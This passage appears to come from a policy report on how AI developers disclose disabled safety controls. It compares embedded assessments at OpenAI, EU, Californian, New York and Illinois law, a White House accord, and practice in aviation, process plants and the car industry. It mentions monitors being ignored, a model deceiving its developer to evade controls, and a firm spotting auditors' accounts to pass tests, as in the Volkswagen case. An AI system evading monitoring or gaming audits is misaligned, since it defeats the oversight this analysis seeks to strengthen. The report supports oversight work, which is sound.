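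*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter pilot, lasting six weeks from early December, in which Transluce assesses the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can request more access and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

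OpenAI can request redactions of private information from Transluce's report, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This seriously limits what outsiders can learn about disabled controls, because the systems OpenAI has acknowledged running without its usual safeguards are internal ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and outsiders will have to rely on it to act on anything they can't read.

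Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Its researchers will help to monitor and debug training runs, and a company that helps to fix a system is poorly placed to judge it afterwards. Their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which may be a sign of independence.

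Critics argue that none of this amounts to what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Von Arx also noted that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

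OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to NPR, OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. CNA reports that companies also worry an assessor might take their secrets to a rival.

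These are reasonable arguments for starting with a small programme, but they don't explain why OpenAI promised more in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but concludes that they fall short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI mentions the White House accord in its announcement but not Altman's promise. OpenAI could narrow the gap later, and its plan with Transluce for a broader assessment in early 2027 suggests that it might.

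Limits on access to conversations and messages are probably the most damaging to an audit of configuration. Exchanges like the one in June that let OpenAI's cybersecurity test continue often take place in chat. A researcher who can search the messages might learn within an hour that people had been ignoring a monitor, or that a temporary exemption had never ended. Assessors who have to request each document can ask only for those they already suspect exist.

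Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or disprove. This gives both sides a definite question to answer, but it can leave out controls the developer has made no claims about. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, so an auditor who wanted to know which OpenAI customers have weaker filters, or no monitoring across requests, would need a different agreement.

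## What laws and agreements require companies to disclose

OpenAI decided what its embedded assessors could see and could have chosen to have none, but a law applies whether or not the company is willing. The European Union and three American states now have laws on the most capable AI models. This section compares them on four points: what the company must disclose, who receives the disclosure, whether it covers the running configuration, and whether it must list disabled controls.

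None of these laws expressly requires companies to list disabled controls. Some could still reveal one, because an official can ask about it or an outside auditor has to check.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

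Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's version, the versions of relevant software, an explanation of how the components fit together, the arrangements for human oversight, signed and dated test reports, and relevant changes over the system's life.

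The technical documentation described in Annex IV of the EU AI Act is closer to a configuration record than anything American laws require. A provider that switched off a filter for every customer would probably have to record the change. However, Annex IV has no heading for disabled controls and doesn't mention exemptions for particular customers. The provider keeps the documentation itself, for ten years under Article 18, and has to give it to a national authority only on a reasoned request under Article 21.

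Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. This assessment, which is also required before release, checks the system against the Act's requirements, and providers carry it out themselves for most listed uses. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

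A provider that expects to exempt some customers from a filter can describe the exemption in the first assessment, so that using it later does not count as a substantial modification. An auditor would find the exemption described there but might not learn which customers had it or since when.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Providers do not need an Annex IV file until the date that applies to them.

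The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, training, licence, release date and acceptable-use policy. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, providers must add their test results and, "where applicable", explain how the software components work together.

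The words "where applicable" are open to interpretation. A provider could argue that a classifier is part of the product, not the model, and so can be left out of the explanation. Annex XI does not clearly settle whether it can.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the most specific request for configuration details. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. Under Measure 7.1, the report includes the system prompt and describes the versions of the model on the market or in use and how their safeguards differ.

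If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as two versions, Anthropic would have to explain that one has filters the other lacks. Measure 7.1 doesn't make clear whether a company creates a second version of a model when it turns off a filter for one customer. Anthropic's phrase "two configurations" of one model could support either reading.

Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days.

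Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a list of the accounts that skip a classifier. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access to it, including to its source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing such a request or giving misleading information. The Commission can therefore probably obtain a full list of disabled controls for a model on the European market, but only if it asks for one.

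Article 2 of the Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research and testing before a system or model reaches the market. This second exclusion probably covers the internal prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether it covers the other model in that attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

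### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Section 22757.12(a) requires these large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful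 human oversight, or escaping control.

Under section 22757.12(c), the developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions" on use. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as the report.

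Such a report would describe the model and the rules for ordinary users. It would probably not have to include an exemption for selected customers, which is almost by definition not generally applicable. The law also doesn't require companies to disclose the system prompt, filter thresholds or anything else that would let a reader reconstruct the running configuration.

Each large developer largely decides for itself what counts as "substantially modified", because section 22757.12(a)(6) requires it to explain in its framework how it makes that decision. The law also defines a frontier model by its training, so a company could reasonably argue that turning off a separate filter does not modify the model. Two developers could both comply even if one promises a new report whenever it weakens a safeguard and the other promises one only when it retrains the model.

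Section 22757.12(d) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty is the most likely to cover a system like the one OpenAI was testing in July, but officials receive a summary of the company's conclusions, not its settings. The law does not address a company that never assessed a particular use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

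Incident reports are also unlikely to reveal a disabled control. Section 22757.13 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a monitor that is off does not count as one. In most cases, an incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

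It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. Even if the models did deceive the company, the state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

California has more power over what companies say. Section 22757.12(e) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The law also penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to use a biology classifier for every customer, it would break the law by exempting some of them, but it wouldn't have to report the exemptions. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Like the FTC's rules on deception, the risk of penalties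 gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

Employees may be the most likely source of information about a disabled control. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. A salesperson who arranges an exemption would not normally be covered by that section, although the state's general whistleblower law might protect them.

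The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a developer agreed to give the Pentagon a model that rarely refuses requests and to keep its settings secret, it might argue that it didn't have to describe the arrangement to California.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law's text offers less support for the part about verification. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect systems and doesn't require developers to hire auditors.

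Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and they treat the level of detail in the frameworks as a choice the state has yet to make. If California required a framework to name the controls a company relies on and who may waive them, officials would have specific claims to check. The writers know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. One has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

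Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the result "foundational but limited".

California's 2026 legislation on independent checking, SB 813 and AB 1405, mainly concerns the people who do the checking. The original version of SB 813 had the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The original version of AB 1405 set up a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Neither version required developers to hand over their settings. A certifier could have asked for a list of disabled controls, but only from a developer that wanted a certificate.

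### New York and Illinois

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeats most of California's duties, including the framework, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements. Law firms still disagree about some details. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people, but the amended text has 50, the same as California.

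New York is somewhat stricter in other ways. Section 1421 requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk. Section 1422 shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and developers need the state's agreement to provide internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months. Penalties under section 1427 rise to $3 million after a first violation. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped a requirement for third-party audits from the final version.

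Section 1428 requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement listing the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the statement is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. It must also contain "all the information required by the office", which refers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can also make rules.

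The office could try to use these powers to ask for a list of disabled controls. Companies would then have to renew the statement after any material change, so the list might stay current. A developer would probably object that the legislature meant the statement as a registration form, and the items in section 1428 partly support that objection.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent checks. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, section 10(d) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes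 work as intended.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports on any material deviations from the requirements, the reasons for them, and the company's internal controls.

How much of the running configuration the audit covers depends mainly on the company's framework. The Act limits the audit to section 10, which includes the duty to follow the framework, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations. If the framework commits the company to running a biology classifier for all customers, the auditor has to check that it does, and a group of customers without the classifier could be a material deviation. If the framework allows exemptions for vetted customers, the same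 group might not appear in the report. The duty to assess internal controls could fill this gap, but the Act mentions only the staff responsible for those controls and doesn't specify whether the duty covers technical controls such as filters.

Officials may not see everything the auditor finds. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but section 10(d)(4) still allows redactions to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. A list of exempt customers would be an obvious candidate. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have some unredacted reports.

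Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements a year later. The law gives no later date for transparency reports or the ban on misleading statements, so they presumably begin in 2027 too. If so, a large developer would have to summarise risk assessments in 2027 under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028, although it will already have one for California.

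### Federal law and the White House accord

The United States has no equivalent national law. CNA explained in September 2026 that AI developers have no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. Turning off a filter does not by itself trigger any of these rules.

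Two federal measures could add to this. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The government could examine the configuration a company plans to launch, but not later changes. In July, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) described a bill that would require annual independent compliance audits nationwide.

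President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes most of its text.

Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent auditor or evaluator will check the same thing, and a committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

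That wording comes closer to addressing disabled controls than anything in the state laws. Anthropic's open test network was not operating as intended, and neither was a monitor whose alerts OpenAI's staff read but did not act on. But a filter that a company has deliberately waived for a customer is doing what the company intended, so an auditor who took the phrase literally would look for failures and overlook the waivers.

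The accord doesn't require companies to tell the government or the public anything, and for now each company can decide what its auditor sees. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, though the companies will meet to set standards. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law later.

### A classifier switched off six weeks after release

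An invented case illustrates the differences. A large American developer releases a model on March 1, 2027, with a biology classifier on for everyone. On April 12, it switches the classifier off for 40 research companies that had complained about blocked questions. It doesn't announce the change, and no harm results. The developer sells the model in Europe and all three states, and it has signed both the EU Code of Practice and the White House accord.

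The AI Office in Brussels would probably be the first official body to learn of the exemption, but only if the company decides that it materially undermines the company's safety case. If the exemption also counts as a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish updating its Model Report before April 12, and the AI Office would receive the update by about April 19. The company could argue that it changed only a filter, not the model, or that 40 vetted customers make no material difference. In that case, the exemption might appear in the next six-monthly update, around September 1, if the company treats the customers' access as a separate version.

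The AI Act itself would not require automatic notice. The company might revise its Annex XI documentation, but the AI Office would see it only on request. The Commission could ask on April 13 and get an accurate answer within weeks, but it would have no particular reason to ask. The high-risk rules would not apply until December 2027, and then only if someone was using the system for a high-risk purpose.

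In California, New York and Illinois, whether the company must publicly disclose the change depends on its own test for a substantially modified model. If turning off a classifier meets the test, the company must publish a new transparency report by April 12, and officials can read it that day, though a summary might not mention the 40 customers. If the change doesn't meet the test, none of the three laws requires public disclosure. The quarterly summaries would not cover it, because they are about use inside the company.

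The March transparency report could cause the company more trouble. If it stated that every biology request passes through a classifier, it became inaccurate on April 12. The state laws ban making misleading statements but have no rule on whether a company must correct a statement that was true when published. An attorney general could treat the uncorrected report as a claim the company is still making, but would first have to learn about the exemption, perhaps from an employee.

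The Illinois auditor could not begin until January 1, 2028, almost nine months after the change. The law sets no deadline for the first report and doesn't define the period it must cover. Since the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, the auditor might examine only what happened from then on. If the company had restored the classifier before 2028, the audit could miss the entire time it was off. If the classifier was still off and the framework committed the company to using it for everyone, the auditor should report a deviation, and officials would receive a redacted copy of the report up to 30 days after the company received the original.

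Under the accord, the company's auditor might notice the exemption at any time and tell the board, but no one would have to tell an official.

The timetable changes if there is a catastrophe. Suppose a thief takes over one of the 40 accounts and uses the model's help to make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The company would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. It would have to report to California within 15 days of discovering the incident. Even these reports need only a short, plain statement of what happened, so officials might have to ask whether the classifier was on.

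If the classifier had instead failed without the company noticing, an Illinois auditor, an evaluator under the accord or the Commission's own experts might find the fault, provided they tested the system as it runs for those customers. None of the texts clearly requires such a test.

### The four questions answered

| Instrument | What the company must disclose | To whom | Does it reach the running configuration? | Must it list disabled controls? |
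|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 11, Annex IV), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation, including versions, components, tests and changes | National authorities, on request | Largely, if kept up to date | No, though some would appear as changes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 53, Annex XI) | Documentation of the model, its training and, for the most powerful, its tests | AI Office, on request | Partly; unclear for filters outside the model | No |
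| Commission's powers (Articles 91 and 92), since August 2026 | Whatever information the Commission needs to assess compliance | European Commission | Yes, if it asks | Only if it asks |
| EU Code of Practice (Measures 7.1 and 7.6), voluntary | Model Report with the system prompt and differences in safeguards between versions | AI Office | Yes, in part | Not by name; unclear for single customers |
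| California SB 53 (sections 22757.12 and 22757.13) | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, serious incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services for summaries and incidents | Hardly | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as first proposed | Nothing directly; they concern certifiers and auditors | Certifiers, if a developer wants a certificate | Only if a certifier asks | No |
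| New York RAISE Act (sections 1421, 1422 and 1428), from January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | Hardly, unless the office asks for more | No; the office's power to require it is untested |
| Illinois SB 315 (section 10), audits from January 2028 | Much the same as California, plus an annual audit report | Auditor in full; officials and the public with redactions | As far as the framework makes promises about it | No, but the auditor must report material deviations |
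| White House accord, voluntary | Evidence that controls operate as intended | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Probably, within the access each company allows | No; waivers may count as intended |

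## How aviation, industry and carmakers report disabled safety equipment

Airlines and chemical plants keep lists of safety equipment that is out of service. No AI law expressly requires a similar list for AI systems. Equipment sometimes breaks or needs testing, and stopping the flight or process each time would be very costly, so both industries have rules for operating while a piece of safety equipment is out of service. The rules for cars have more gaps, and cases involving Uber, Tesla and Volkswagen resemble some recent disputes about AI.

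### An airline's minimum equipment list

An aircraft's certificate depends on its installed equipment working, so without exceptions a broken landing light would ground an aircraft even if it flew only in daylight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore lets an airline fly with certain items out of service if they are on the airline's FAA-approved minimum equipment list. The official guidance is the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023).

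A board of specialists uses the manufacturer's proposal to develop a master list for each type of aircraft, showing which equipment may be out of service during flight, and the FAA approves it. Each airline then adapts the master list to its own equipment and flights. The airline can make the conditions stricter but not looser, and an FAA inspector must approve its list and any later change. Any item that affects airworthiness but isn't on the list, such as a wing or an engine, has to work.

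Each entry gives the number of items installed, the number that must work, the conditions for flying without the others, and a repair category.

| Category | Time limit for repair | Extension the airline can grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set in the entry, for example as a number of days or flights | None |
| B | 3 calendar days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 calendar days | One, of up to 10 days |
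| D | 120 calendar days | None |

Limits in days exclude the day someone recorded the fault. If a pilot records a category B fault at 10 am on January 26, the airline has until the end of January 29 to repair it.

Suppose instead that the fault is in the distance measuring equipment, a radio device that shows the crew their distance from a ground station. The airline's list puts it in category C (an invented detail) and allows flights without it below about 24,000 feet (a condition the FAA gives as an example). After the pilot records the fault, the airline checks the entry and defers the repair. A mechanic disconnects the device, if the entry requires it, and puts a placard beside the controls so later crews know not to use it. The dispatcher notes the fault in the document that releases the flight and plans a route below the altitude limit. The crew must be able to read the list themselves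 before takeoff.

The airline now has until the end of February 5 to repair the device. Meanwhile, a supervisor reviews the reason for any delay and the expected repair date. The airline can extend the deadline once, to February 15 at the latest, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours of doing so. Any further extension needs the FAA's permission. If the deadline passes without a repair, the aircraft can't legally fly. Once the device works again, the mechanic records the repair and removes the placard.

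The FAA doesn't accept vague conditions, such as allowing an item to be out of service "provided procedures do not require its use". It also expects airlines to consider how faults might interact. An airline proposing a new item for the master list has to describe the "next most critical failure", which presumably means the worst thing that could break while the item is out of service. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, that failure would have been an open network, which the tests had.

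### Bypasses in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Workers sometimes have to bypass a function to test or replace a sensor while the plant is running. Operators in the control room should still see the sensor's readings and alarms, but the sensor can no longer trigger a shutdown. Microsoft's "annotate only" setting for content filters has a similar effect.

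The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, IEC (2016), covers them from design to maintenance and modification. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, quotes many of its rules on bypasses.

Before workers bypass a safety function in a running plant, someone has to analyse the hazards and show that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. A compensating measure is a planned, documented and temporary way of managing the risk while the safety system is degraded. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to an industry committee on the standard since 1994, says the best measure is another device that does the same job. Otherwise a person has to do it, and needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. Someone also has to check that a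 human could react in time.

Every bypass then needs authorisation. Marszal suggests approvals from the instrument engineers, operations staff and management. According to clauses Elliott quotes in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, the standard requires a key lock, password or similar control to prevent unauthorised bypasses. It also suggests that plants consider limiting the number of simultaneous bypasses. Bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. Staff record each bypass in a log, and the operators' screens can also show when a function is off.

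IEC 61511 requires each plant to set its own maximum time for a bypass. Marszal explains that engineers assume a repair time when they calculate how reliable a safety function is, so a bypass that lasts longer than that makes their calculation wrong. They often assume 72 hours, which he says is based on a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and has to wait for Monday's day shift.

A long bypass can make a safety function much more likely to fail when needed. Suppose a function in a plant that runs all year fails one time in 200 when needed, and workers bypass it for 72 hours once a year. The function is then off for about 0.8% of the time, which raises its overall chance of failing when needed from 0.5% to about 1.3%. If someone forgets to restore it and the bypass lasts 30 days, the chance is nearly 9%. Compensating measures would reduce both figures.

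Forgotten bypasses are a common worry, so the Energy Institute, a professional body, includes them in its performance measures for the industry. One measure is the number of safety-critical devices that are bypassed or out of service, and another is the number overdue for return to service after an authorised bypass. An AI company could publish similar counts without naming customers.

The log covers only functions that staff know are off. To find hidden faults, the standard also requires periodic proof tests, which check that a safety function would still work if needed.

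### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system added. Volvo had equipped it to warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically, including for pedestrians. Those functions were on when a person drove but were switched off whenever Uber's system took over.

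Uber and Volvo gave crash investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) two technical reasons for switching the braking off. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and Volvo hadn't designed the brakes to prioritize between commands from two systems.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it didn't alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

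The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have missed the woman in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at under 10 mph.

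Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. As the manufacturer, it also had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concludes that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

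In the terms of IEC 61511, the human operator was the compensating measure, and Uber had weakened that too. It had removed a second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could have seen the woman throughout the last 5.6 seconds, so relying on a person to intervene was plausible, but Uber had little assurance that the person would be watching.

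The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had solved at least the radar problem by changing its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Someone might have asked for that change earlier if the decision to disable the braking had come with an expiry date.

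Outsiders had little chance to ask about disabled safety equipment because Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving automated-vehicle tests, and companies could choose whether to send federal regulators a safety self-assessment. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessment compulsory and having Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks.

The choice of baseline would also have mattered. Uber said that every system required by federal safety standards was still working, so a regulator would have had to compare the car with the one Volvo sold, rather than with the legal minimum, to see that the emergency braking was off.

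### Tesla's hidden setting

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, depends on a driver who is ready to take over. It reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and if they ignore the reminders, it can shut off for the rest of the trip. In June 2023, a hacker reported finding a hidden setting that removed the reminders. People called it "Elon mode", after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

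On July 26, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent Tesla a special order, a legal demand for information. The agency asked for details of the setting, including how many cars and drivers Tesla had authorised to use it. NHTSA was concerned that drivers without reminders would pay less attention, and that more people would try to activate the setting now that they knew about it.

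In its order, NHTSA came close to demanding a configuration disclosure. It identified a particular safety control, compared the special setting with the Autopilot most drivers had, and asked who was exempt from the control. The equivalent question for an AI company would be how many accounts skip a particular filter.

However, NHTSA asked only after an outsider had found the setting. A hacker can examine the software in a car, but an exemption on an AI company's servers would be much harder to find. Tesla replied by the August deadline, but NHTSA agreed to treat the answers as confidential, so the public didn't learn from them how many cars had the setting.

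### Volkswagen's two configurations

Uber had a technical reason for disabling a control, but Volkswagen did it to cheat a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software in diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold almost half a million of these cars in the United States and later said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

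The United States already required carmakers seeking approval for a model to list any device or software that changed how the emissions controls worked, and to justify anything that made them less effective. Volkswagen left its software off the list. A duty to list disabled controls therefore wouldn't stop a company willing to lie, although it would make the lie easier to punish.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted to the software only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

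An AI company could cheat much as Volkswagen did, by recognising an auditor's account and applying stricter filters to it. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this. A difference between the tested and public versions isn't deceptive if the company describes it accurately. Still, the Volkswagen case is a reason for auditors to run some tests from accounts that the company can't link to them.

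### What carries over to AI

The aviation and plant rules have four features that an AI company could copy in its own record of disabled controls.

| Feature | Airline | Process plant | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named baseline | The certified aircraft and its master list | The safety function as designed | The public product, written policy or tested configuration |
| Expiry date | The repair deadline | The maximum bypass time | A date when the filter comes back on unless someone renews the exemption |
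| Compensating measure | Flying below a certain altitude | A second sensor, or a person watching | Staff reading transcripts during a test with the classifiers off |
| Named approver | An FAA inspector for the list, airline staff for each deferral | Authorised plant staff | A manager with the authority to stop the test |

An expiry date would probably be the easiest to adopt. Anthropic said that its zero-retention exception would last until a replacement was ready, but an airline can't put off a repair indefinitely while it waits for a part. Some AI exemptions, such as the Glasswing partners' access to a model without cybersecurity filters, have nothing to repair. For those, the date would be a deadline for deciding whether the exemption is still needed.

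Compensating measures would help only if someone checked them. Under the plant rules, someone would have had to confirm before the tests began that Anthropic's test network was isolated.

Aviation's use of an outside approver is harder to apply to AI, because no AI regulator has a master list of controls that a company may turn off. The FAA can write such a list because every aircraft of a type starts from the same certified design, and later changes to that design need approval. AI companies approve their own exemptions, as industrial plants do, so an outside auditor would also have to judge whether the approver was independent enough to refuse.

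The number of AI controls also makes disclosure harder. A developer that exempts 40 customers from three filters each has 120 exceptions to report, before counting changes to prompts and thresholds. A mechanic can put a placard on each broken device, but an AI company would need software to generate most of its list of exceptions.

AI safety controls also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A ten-day repair limit works for an aircraft whose design stays the same, but an AI company might replace a filter, its threshold and the model behind it in that time. The company would have to record which version of each control an exemption applied to.

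AI controls can also fail partially. The FAA counts an item as inoperative if it doesn't consistently work within its approved limits, even if it still partly works. An AI company could similarly treat a filter as inoperative if it blocked less than, say, 95% of a standard set of harmful requests. But attackers invent new methods, so a filter could keep its score while protecting people less and less. Fable 5's original cybersecurity filter might have passed such a test the day before Amazon's researchers found a way past it.

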